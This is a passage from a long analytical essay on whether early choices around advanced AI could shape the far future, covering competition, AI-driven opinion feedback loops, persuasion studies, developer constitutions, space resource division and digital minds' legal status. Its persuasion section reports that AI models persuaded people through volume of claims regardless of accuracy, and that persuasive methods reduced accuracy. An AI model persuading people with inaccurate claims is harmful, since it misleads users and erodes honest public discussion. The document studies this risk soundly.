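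Christiano hopes that aligned AI could separate deliberation from competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, might like to work out what they really want and settle their disagreements. But neither can safely stop competing while they think, and years of competition may change who they are. With aligned AI, they could leave the business and the fighting to their AI systems and take as long as they needed to think, so their conclusions wouldn't depend on which beliefs had been useful for winning. Once they had decided what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources.

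He doesn't expect a complete separation. Alice and Bob need to learn from each other, but any conversation gives them a chance to manipulate each other, and aligning their AI doesn't solve that. They may also find out who is winning before they have agreed how the winner should treat the loser. Competition also does some good, because a community that reasons badly normally loses influence to one that reasons well. If the first community's AI protected its share of the world, the community could waste that share on something absurd.

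Carlsmith doubts that good values would always compete on equal terms, even with perfectly aligned AI. People who refuse to lie or cause suffering have fewer strategies, and protecting fragile human bodies takes resources. His extreme case is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would sign a treaty against such waste because it wants to use the galaxy for paperclips, but locusts wouldn't, because they want to burn through resources.

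Coordination can therefore end an arms race that both sides dislike, but it can't satisfy locusts. Other groups would have to prevent locusts from arising or hold them off. Carlsmith says people often assure him that defenders would have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him.

### Change or permanence

If a lasting institution controls the world, it could lock in its founders' goals, which may still guide it in a million years. If competition continues, selection will preserve those goals only while they help their holders compete. Predictions about the far future would then depend more on what succeeds in competition than on what the founders wanted.

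Assadi describes three conditions that could stop selection. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Several powers could agree to ban them together. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals, although it wouldn't gain a share of unclaimed space this way. AGI could help with the first two by enforcing the rules without changing its own goals.

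Assadi argues that if selection is inevitable unless at least one of these conditions holds, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have failed, that minimum is 12.5%. Getting it below 1% would require about a 79% chance for each. But selection may not be inevitable without them. In the earlier example, the group with fixed spending kept 88% of everything without a ban on its rival's way of life, though something had to protect its property.

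Lock-in can also follow selection. Suppose that the growth gap is ten percentage points and that a treaty eventually fixes each group's share of the world permanently. The slower-growing group, which started with 90%, still has 77% if they sign the treaty after 10 years, but only 6% if they sign it after 50. The treaty preserves whatever competition has produced by then, and competition may also have changed what the signatories want.

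Competition might even make one way of life permanent by itself. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it's generally safer and restricting it probably costs them money. Assadi suggests that practices like this survive partly because technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate them. At technological maturity there would be no new inventions to change what works best, so the most competitive way of life could remain dominant indefinitely without anyone enforcing it. If competition would lead to the same way of life from almost any starting point, improving people's values today would have little effect on the very long run unless it also helped them limit the competition.

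Limiting competition has its own dangers, as Assadi acknowledges, and Hanson's objection to a strong central power applies here too. A narrower agreement would carry less of that risk. For example, countries could go on competing in everything else but ban the mistreatment of digital workers, so that none gained business by allowing it.

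## How AI could shape what people believe and value

Competition changes a society's values mainly by determining whose way of life spreads. AI could also change them through ordinary conversation. More than a billion people use language models, most commonly for writing, editing and generating ideas, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day. If most of these people consult a few models that all lean the same way on a moral question, public opinion could shift without anyone planning it or winning an argument.

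### The feedback loop

Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Some people who consult the models change their minds, and their later posts, essays and ratings reflect their new opinions. Developers then train the next models on this writing and these ratings.

Suppose that 55% of what people write about octopus farming defends it. Undecided users ask a model trained on this text and read that most people find octopus farming acceptable. Some of them come to agree and say so online, so the next model is trained on text that is 60% in favour, even though nobody has discovered anything new about octopuses.

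*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how an AI and its users can make each other overconfident. In the model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving noisy private evidence and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the result already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then includes their overconfident beliefs in its next announcement, and the cycle repeats.

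Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the AI announces one extra unit of confidence, each person takes on λ₂ units of it, and the AI then takes back λ₁λ₂ units from each of the N − 1 people. The loop feeds itself if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer, however much good evidence its members keep collecting. At or below it, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the loop reinforces itself if both weights are above 0.1.

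With a billion users, the threshold looks very easy to cross, but as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people don't give every member of a huge crowd the same weight as a friend. Suppose the AI averages its users' opinions, so that together they count as much as one person. Then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the loop reinforces itself only if λ₂ is above 1, which means people trust the AI more than themselves. So the number of users may matter less than whether the AI treats their opinions as independent evidence.

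The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns for itself. An AI that learns mathematics from computer-checked proofs has a source of evidence that doesn't depend on its users' opinions. Nobody has a similar check for most moral questions, so the loop is more worrying there.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. For example, the average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring started near the middle of the scale and ended around 0.9 out of 1. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

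The same researchers also studied real people, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering ChatGPT's models. The moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. But the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates the researchers could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

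Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't sure why the drops happened. People's questions to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to what they believe. Someone who stops asking about religion and starts asking for help with tax forms may have the same faith as before.

The loop could narrow or redirect beliefs for generations only if several conditions held. Popular models would need to share a lean, or a narrow range of ideas, that differs from what people would otherwise think. People would have to pick it up from the models, and either remember it or keep hearing it. Their changed opinions would then have to influence the training of later models more than new evidence and any corrections by developers did. This would all have to continue as new companies, models and generations of users replaced the old ones.

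A small bias can also grow without retraining. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) considers an AI that slightly slants people's messages when it rewrites them. Each message shifts its readers' opinions a little. The same AI then slants the messages those readers write, so the bias grows as opinions spread through the network.

### How similar the models' answers are

People who use different AI models are more likely to drift in the same direction if those models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that the answers were surprisingly similar. They asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared time to a river. They also gave the models 100 other open-ended requests and scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 meaning the same. In 79% of cases, a single model's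 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, used several identical phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are hard to interpret. Answers to the same request tend to share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they can score highly even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity seems to be real. But nobody gave the same requests to a matched group of people, and many of them might also have compared time to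 a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, of the 12 topics they tested, time drew some of the least varied responses from models, and that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. This is encouraging because it means the models can still produce less common ideas, but it may not help much if most people never ask for them.

Researchers have also found that people's writing becomes more alike when they use AI, but much of the similarity is in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved people's stories but made them more similar to each other. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same. If AI makes people's writing sound alike without changing their opinions,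 it will have very little effect on the long-run future in this respect.

A worse possibility is that AI preserves today's opinions along with today's vocabulary. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) points out that models learn current norms and biases, reproduce them worldwide, and so help shape later models' training data. A model trained on the writing of 1800 would have learned from a great deal of text defending slavery. Its users might still have turned against slavery, but they would have been disagreeing with their main source of advice.

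### How much chatbots change minds, and for how long

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for about nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to provide lots of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

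A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI's main advantage seems to be that it can produce far more information. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

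The information didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

The effects do fade, though. The table shows how much of the original change in opinion remained when researchers contacted people again.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect left | Share of human persuaders' effect left |
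| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% | No comparison |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) | Five weeks | 57% | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% | 5% |

The five-week experiment on immigration began with 5,198 people, and 3,412 of them answered the later survey. The effects of AI and human persuasion were almost the same size at the start and faded at almost the same rate. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised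 it by about 7p. But when people had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The 14% that remained suggests opinions fall back quickly at first and then more slowly, so a small part of the change might last for years. But the experiments used different models and issues, so this comparison is only suggestive.

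Chatbots may affect people's moral views differently from their opinions on policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements and that the shift was at least as large two weeks later. But the study had only about 50 participants and followed them for only two weeks.

A change in opinion can last after people forget the conversation that caused it, if they keep having similar ones. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the change remains a month later. One such conversation a month would eventually keep their opinion between about 7 and 17 points from where it started. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first and nobody argues the other side. If the conversations stopped, most of the change would fade.

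People might well keep having personal conversations with AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. *Tailored to you* found that participants felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on.

In most of these persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue. In real politics, opposing campaigns could each use persuasive AI, and their efforts might largely cancel out, as advertising often does. If every popular model leaned the same way, the effect would be harder to cancel. It could be much weaker than deliberate persuasion and still matter more, because people would encounter it every day and might not notice it.

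*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a short warning before talking to the AI helped protect participants from being persuaded. Labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive, according to the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also note that the typical conversation in their study lasted 14 minutes, and that most people won't give a political campaign that much attention unless they are paid.

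Models also adapt to their users, which could slow any convergence. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, found that Claude expressed the same values as the user in about 20% of its supportive replies, but in only 1.2% of replies that strongly resisted the user. A model that agreed with everyone might make each user more certain of their existing opinion, rather than push them all towards the same one. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personalised models could replace one large echo chamber with a separate one for each user.

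### The principles developers give their models

Developers have to decide how a model responds when someone asks whether eating meat is wrong. The model could give an opinion, present the arguments on each side, or ask what the person already thinks. If a billion people asked a question like this each year, that decision would affect every answer they received.

Some developers now write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a central part in training Claude. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing rules, partly because it thinks that narrow training can change a model's whole character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about people. The philosopher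 Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, so one person's choice of words may influence how millions of people hear moral questions discussed. Several Claude models also contributed to it, which gives existing models an unusually direct influence on the character of later ones.

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet trained any models on it and planned to use a revised version from 2027. So the draft shows what Microsoft intends rather than how its models behave.

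Anthropic wants Claude to act well despite moral uncertainty and disagreement, and says that by good values it doesn't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". But its constitution for Claude could still favour some values over others. A critique in Lawfare argues that the constitution's emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing is distinctly Western and liberal. A user who thinks duties to parents come before personal choice might get polite advice that assumes the opposite.

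Microsoft puts more emphasis on leaving decisions to people. It plans to test whether a model refuses to make high-stakes personal decisions for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft also wants its models to discourage excessive dependence and avoid flattery. But it hasn't settled which values the models should have. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* notes that the company asked the public how to "cement the right values" in its models and what "human flourishing" means in concrete terms.

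The companies are closer on human control. Neither wants its models to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic ranks support for human oversight above ethics in general, because training is imperfect and could give a model bad values that it cannot detect. It limits this ranking to the present period of AI development, so AI's own moral judgement could count for more later. Microsoft's draft requires its models to remain subordinate to humanity and to fail a task if completing it would break the rules.

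These choices could affect what people think about AI itself. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft says its models are not conscious and rejects the idea of welfare for AI systems, while Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. People who ask a chatbot whether it can suffer may therefore get different answers depending on which company made it. If one company came to dominate the market, its answer could become the standard one long before anybody had good evidence for it.

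Both companies intend to revise their documents, so neither document is permanent. But the companies decide on the revisions themselves, and one whose model tells people things they don't want to hear may lose users to competitors. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes giving users several AI voices with different outlooks, which would make any one developer's choices less important. This would work only if the voices really disagreed, and today's models are so similar that using models from several companies probably wouldn't be enough.

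### AI that helps people think

When a chatbot changes someone's mind, it may have given them a good reason. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests this by comparing conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which ordinary people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. Across 4,088 conversations and 65 policy questions, AI tended to move average opinion in a similar way to the polls. About 44% of participants said that talking to the AI had changed their views. The result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who trusts careful public discussion, though it doesn't prove that the new opinions were better.

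AI may also reach people who wouldn't listen to a human opponent. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and helped groups with different opinions find common ground. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes evidence that people are less defensive with chatbots because they see them as better informed and less biased. That trust can also be dangerous, since other experiments have used AI to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

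People who want to improve their moral views might do better with an AI that makes them work out the arguments than with one that gives them a conclusion. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own political opinion while an AI presented the other side quickly felt more sympathetic to their opponents. Those who had to argue against their own opinion seemed to gain understanding more slowly but keep it for longer. This pattern may not be real, because few people in this second group took part in the follow-up and many didn't do the exercise properly.

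AI could help people reflect on their beliefs and values in ways that are hard to arrange today. It could find the best objection to someone's view, point out where two of their principles conflict, or describe a policy from the position of people who had no say in it. It could do this for a president as easily as for a student, whereas human advisers may hold back criticism for fear of losing their jobs. But a ruler who dislikes criticism could ask for an AI that never offers any. Whether people who reflect for long enough would come to agree on good values is a separate and much harder question.

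The feedback loop could spread these improvements as well as mistakes. If AI made good arguments win slightly more often, people would write those arguments down and later AI models would learn them. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which people and AI can improve each other, settle into a fragile balance, or decline together into a narrow range of ideas. In its simulation, relying more on AI could push them into decline. The variables are too abstract to show how close we are to that point, but the model suggests that people need to keep producing some ideas without AI.

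### From months to centuries

Short experiments can measure how a conversation with an AI affects the person who has it. Researchers decide at random who talks to the AI, so they can be fairly sure that it caused any difference between those who did and those who didn't. They can also compare AI designs. The results can make some scenarios about the far future less plausible. If most of a conversation's effect disappears within a year, a single persuasion campaign is unlikely to shape people's values in the year 3000 just by being memorable.

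Researchers have rarely waited even a year to measure how AI affects people's opinions. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after people had seen or talked to the AI. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that controlled trials of AI use typically last weeks, and that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them.

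Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run larger and longer randomised studies on their own chatbots, but this would solve only part of the problem. If AI changes the news, textbooks and what everybody's friends think, it also changes the control group, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the full effect. Participants' new opinions also need time to enter the training data of later models, which may come from different companies. Even a ten-year study would be too short to show how children who learned to read with a chatbot go on to raise their own children.

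A temporary change in opinion can also have a permanent result if it happens just before a binding decision. Suppose countries vote on a treaty about digital minds a month after AI systems have discussed the subject with most of the voters. A year later, most of those voters might have returned to their old opinions, but a treaty with no amendment procedure would still be in force.

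## How early rules for space and digital minds could persist

Two binding decisions could come soon after AGI and affect almost everything that follows. One is how to divide the resources of space, which include nearly all the energy and matter civilisation could ever use. The other is what legal status to give digital minds, which could become most of the population.

### From faster industry to other galaxies

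It's too expensive to send much into space. AI could change that if robots could build more robots from materials they found there. A mining operation on an asteroid could make solar panels, use their power to mine more, and keep growing. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send self-copying probes with AI on board to other galaxies, where each would find raw materials, build a new swarm and launch more probes. A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only for braking. The table shows how long the swarm would have to collect sunlight to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's output into power and that the launcher wastes half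 of that power.

| Braking rocket | Share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time for 30-gram machines | Time for 500-tonne machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 500-tonne machine is a cautious design from 1980, and the 30-gram one is a guess based on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Nobody can build either yet. We can calculate the energy for a given mass from known physics, but the mass itself is a forecast about engineering. Even the slowest case in the table takes only about as long as people have been farming.

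Armstrong and Sandberg would get the material for the swarm by taking Mercury apart, which they estimate would take 31 years. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this step in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat does look like a serious obstacle. Lifting all of Mercury's material into space takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy supplied goes into lifting. Most of the material would be lifted in the last four years. If even half of the energy supplied then became heat at the surface, Mercury would have to glow at about 11,000°C to shed it, which is twice as hot as the surface of the Sun and far above the temperature at which the mining robots would melt.

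Thirty-one years looks far too short to take apart the whole planet. But the launch wouldn't require all of it, because a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light could launch the same fleet in about 250 days instead of six hours. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, predicts that builders will use asteroids instead. It suggests that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, though its author told commenters that the construction time was a subjective opinion.

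### A head start in the solar system

One country or company might take most of the Sun's energy before anyone travels to other stars. Growth in a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar panels orbiting the Sun, compounds, so a small lead can become a large one. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives an example in which someone invests $500 million to start a swarm, and a rival who notices four years later has to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put panels closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. The post's guess is that about 30% of what determines the long-term future will be decided at this stage, and most of the rest earlier, on Earth.

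One commenter replied that anyone with the technology would start immediately, because waiting even a year would mean falling hopelessly behind. If so, the leader's head start might be much shorter than four years. Another commenter suspected that there is so much room for growth on Earth that one power could become dominant without going to space.

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that it would be difficult for a leader to trap its rivals on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. A rocket crosses the dangerous zone in about eight minutes, so at today's debris levels only about one launch in 2 million would end in a fatal collision. If debris made the crossing 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of rockets would still get through. About a million tonnes of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst heights, could stop conventional launches, but better-shielded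 rockets might still get through. The analysis is rough, and the note takes more seriously the possibility that someone who had already settled space would deliberately release huge amounts of fine debris.

### Whether the first owners could keep what they took

If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the way they are first divided could last indefinitely. Forethought points out that this could happen by default, whereas an AI-enforced constitution needs someone to design it. Owners could still trade stars or give them away, but the final division would depend heavily on the first.

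Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A laser fired from Andromeda could destroy a planet without warning. But the attackers would see their target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not where a habitat would be if it kept changing course at random.

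Missiles could correct their aim on the way, but they travel slower than light. If the defenders saw a missile launched at 90% of light speed, they would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. Instead of destroying it, they could blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, using far less energy than the attackers used to launch it. Invasion ships would be even easier to deal with, because they would have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

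Threats could help defenders too. Wiblin, presenting Millidge's analysis, recommends keeping hidden weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. A losing side might also wreck its own resources so that the winner gained nothing. But attackers can also make threats. Someone who could burn a neighbour's habitats might be able to demand tribute without conquering anything.

These arguments are weaker for neighbouring stars. The nearest star to the Sun is only about 4.2 light years away, so the information an attacker used to aim would be out of date by about eight and a half years instead of five million. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could still be about 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, which is most of the distance to the Moon. But a Dyson swarm has to stay near its star, where any attacker can find it. Millidge proposes removing the hydrogen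 from the stars and using it to fuel billions of wandering habitats. This is less efficient, and a new settlement couldn't do it.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that attackers would have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years after settlers reached a star, until the settlers had a swarm of their own. Rivals might be only a few years behind, so they could arrive while the first settlers' claim was weakest.

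The post guesses that once both sides have swarms, defending costs about a fifth as much as attacking, or perhaps only a twentieth. If attacking costs k times as much as defending, a group can hold out against everyone else combined only if its share of all resources is at least

1/(k + 1)

That share is about 17% if k is 5 and about 5% if k is 20. Smaller owners would need allies, or enemies who didn't think a war was worth fighting. Millidge expects war between galaxies to be ruinous for both sides, so someone motivated only by greed wouldn't attack, though someone who hated the defender's way of life might. Between neighbouring stars, a short war might be worthwhile if the winner could keep the stars for billions of years.

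The distances and the speed limit in these arguments come from physics, but the cost ratio is a guess about weapons that nobody has built. Millidge, who says he isn't a physicist, also assumes there will be no surprises such as faster-than-light travel. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* raises concern about one possible surprise, a chain reaction that destroys everything it reaches and that no defence could stop.

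### First arrival, auctions and agreed shares

If stars belong to whoever arrives first, fast probes will matter more than an early launch. Suppose one country launches probes at 80% of light speed, and another launches a year later at 99%. The second country's probes take the lead after about 4.2 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Even a ten-year head start would keep the slower probes in front for only about 42 light years, in a galaxy around 100,000 light years across. This rule would give nearly everything to whoever had the best technology during a short period, and it would give everyone a reason to rush.

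An auction of stars would remove the need to rush, and the proceeds could go to everyone. But the richest bidders would get the stars, and there might be very few such bidders if AI had already concentrated ownership. The stars might also sell for very little. If bidders spent $500 trillion, roughly all the private wealth in the world today, on the Milky Way's 250 billion or so stars, the average price would be $2,000. People who sold their claims to cover immediate expenses could leave their descendants without a share of the galaxy.

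Governments could instead agree on shares in advance. Equal shares for 8 billion people would be about 30 stars each, so wealth and technology would matter much less at first. But a country that expected to win a race would accept equal shares only in return for something else, and the formula would reflect the bargaining power of the countries that negotiated it. If people could sell their shares, many poor people might sell too early, and if they couldn't, a bad division would be harder to correct. An agreement is probably easiest to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. (A divided galaxy might contain very good and very bad societies side by side, so its total value could end up somewhere in between.)

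The size of an equal share also depends on who counts as a person. If a company made 72 billion copies of a digital mind and each copy counted, biological people would get a tenth of the stars.

Current law settles very little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space and makes them responsible for what their companies do there, but it leaves unclear who owns what a company mines. Emike Akagbosu argues that this ambiguity could allow a colonial-style scramble for resources. The United States allows its companies to mine asteroids under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says that the Artemis Accords, a set of principles promoted by the United States, also permit this, and that building a Dyson swarm is currently legal.

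*Space governance* (Moorhouse, 2022) argues that international regulation is lagging behind private interest in space, but warns against locking in decisions too early. The Outer Space Treaty is far from locked in, since any country can leave it with a year's notice. It would therefore restrain a leading power only for as long as that power wanted to stay.

### Why digital minds could outnumber people

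Anyone who has one digital worker can make another as soon as they have the hardware. If 1,000 digital minds doubled in number every month, there would be more than 8 billion of them in under two years. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that these minds would probably be much cheaper to support than human bodies. They could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Many might have very short lives, because their owners could save money by deleting them whenever a better version appeared.

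These systems would be easy to copy because they are software, but the number that companies would want can only be forecast. Whether any of this matters morally depends largely on whether the systems feel anything, which is contested. Some theories of consciousness hold that the right kind of information processing is enough, so a program could be conscious, while others hold that consciousness needs a living body, so no program could have it. Some philosophers think that a being with goals can matter morally even without consciousness.

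Companies might also have no commercial reason to build conscious systems, in which case they might run trillions of systems that feel nothing. *Digital Minds* treats the commercial case as highly uncertain, but notes that some influential AI researchers have tried to make systems more capable by giving them features that theories link with consciousness. If those features prove useful, the number of conscious minds could grow very quickly.

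### How early law could shape digital lives

If the law treats a digital mind as ordinary software, its owner can sell, edit or delete it. The mind can't save money or pay for the hardware it needs to keep running. Companies would build businesses around these rules and then have a reason to defend them. Welfare laws could limit what owners did, perhaps by requiring them to store unwanted minds instead of destroying them.

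Rules about copying would affect biological people too. Suppose a country spends $1 trillion a year on a basic income for its 100 million people, which is $10,000 each. If a billion digital minds also qualify, everyone gets about $900. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human would starve. The country could pay digital minds less or limit copying, but most people would find either policy unacceptable if it were applied to a group of humans.

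Voting raises a similar problem, since a party could win any election by paying for enough copies of a loyal supporter. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could have a baby every few minutes or duplicate themselves. We would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, and make people share one vote with their duplicates. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar ones may be fair to digital minds.

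*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating the claim that a single digital mind could benefit more from resources than any human could with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans because there would be so many of them. The distinction matters in practice because limits on copying would help only if the problem is numbers.

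*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* responds to a later paper by Bostrom and Shulman and argues that their approach is too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares their proposals to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it doesn't fit. This criticism is a good reason to be wary of permanent rules. One vote each makes sense for people because they can't split or merge, but we don't know what most digital minds will be like.

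### Two opposite mistakes

The law could deny moral status to beings that have it. Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. That may well be true of the systems its sponsors had in mind, but the same declaration could one day apply to billions of minds that can suffer. Those minds might never complain, because their makers could train them to approve of how they are treated.

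The opposite mistake would be to give rights to systems that feel nothing. Resources that people need could then go to machines with no welfare. If those systems could vote, whoever trained them might control the country. People could be tempted to make this mistake too, because a chatbot can seem like a friend whether or not it feels anything. Developers already disagree about how to treat their own models. Microsoft rejects AI welfare, while Anthropic is uncertain about it.

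Shulman and Bostrom suggest a long-run compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. The human share of the Milky Way would be about 25 million stars. Someone who cares only about humans might think this at least 90% as good as having everything, and someone who wants the greatest total welfare would lose almost nothing.

A compromise that gives digital minds almost the whole galaxy is an attractive way to settle a conflict between two groups that both matter. It is much less useful when we don't know whether the digital minds can feel anything. If they turn out not to be conscious, almost the whole galaxy would go to beings that can't experience anything, which would be very close to the wealthy world with no one to enjoy it that Bostrom described in 2013.

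Legislators could protect digital minds from cruelty without giving them political power. A law against making AI systems act as if they were in agony would do little harm if they felt nothing, and legislators could repeal it later. The right to vote would be harder to revoke, because the new voters could vote to keep it. But digital minds without the vote would depend on the goodwill of people who profited from their work.

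Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and preserve the arrangement. They recognise that it may be wrong to design someone to consent, but reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences because there is no natural default. That may justify choosing a mind's preferences, but it doesn't make the mind's agreement good evidence that the arrangement is fair.

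The rules for digital minds could matter even more in space, where most settlers would probably be digital because a 30-gram probe can't carry humans. They would bring their first laws with them. Forethought describes probes that build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so Earth could send better laws later. But a message could take more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, and the owners there might ignore it. If defence really is much easier than attack, the advantage that protects peaceful settlements from conquest would also protect an owner who mistreated billions of digital minds from anyone trying to rescue them.

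## Whether early effects last or wash out

Every route to lasting change requires that something people do in the next few decades still matters in the distant future. The wash-out objection is that nearly all present actions lose their predictable effect long before then. The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point in 1903, writing that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts reaching more than a few centuries ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), Tarsney adds that it's hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their own choices even over centuries. The best exceptions may be the founders of family fortunes, who could reasonably expect their investments to benefit distant heirs.

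Research on forecasting isn't encouraging either. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance by five years out but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no data set on forecasts that reach more than a century ahead.

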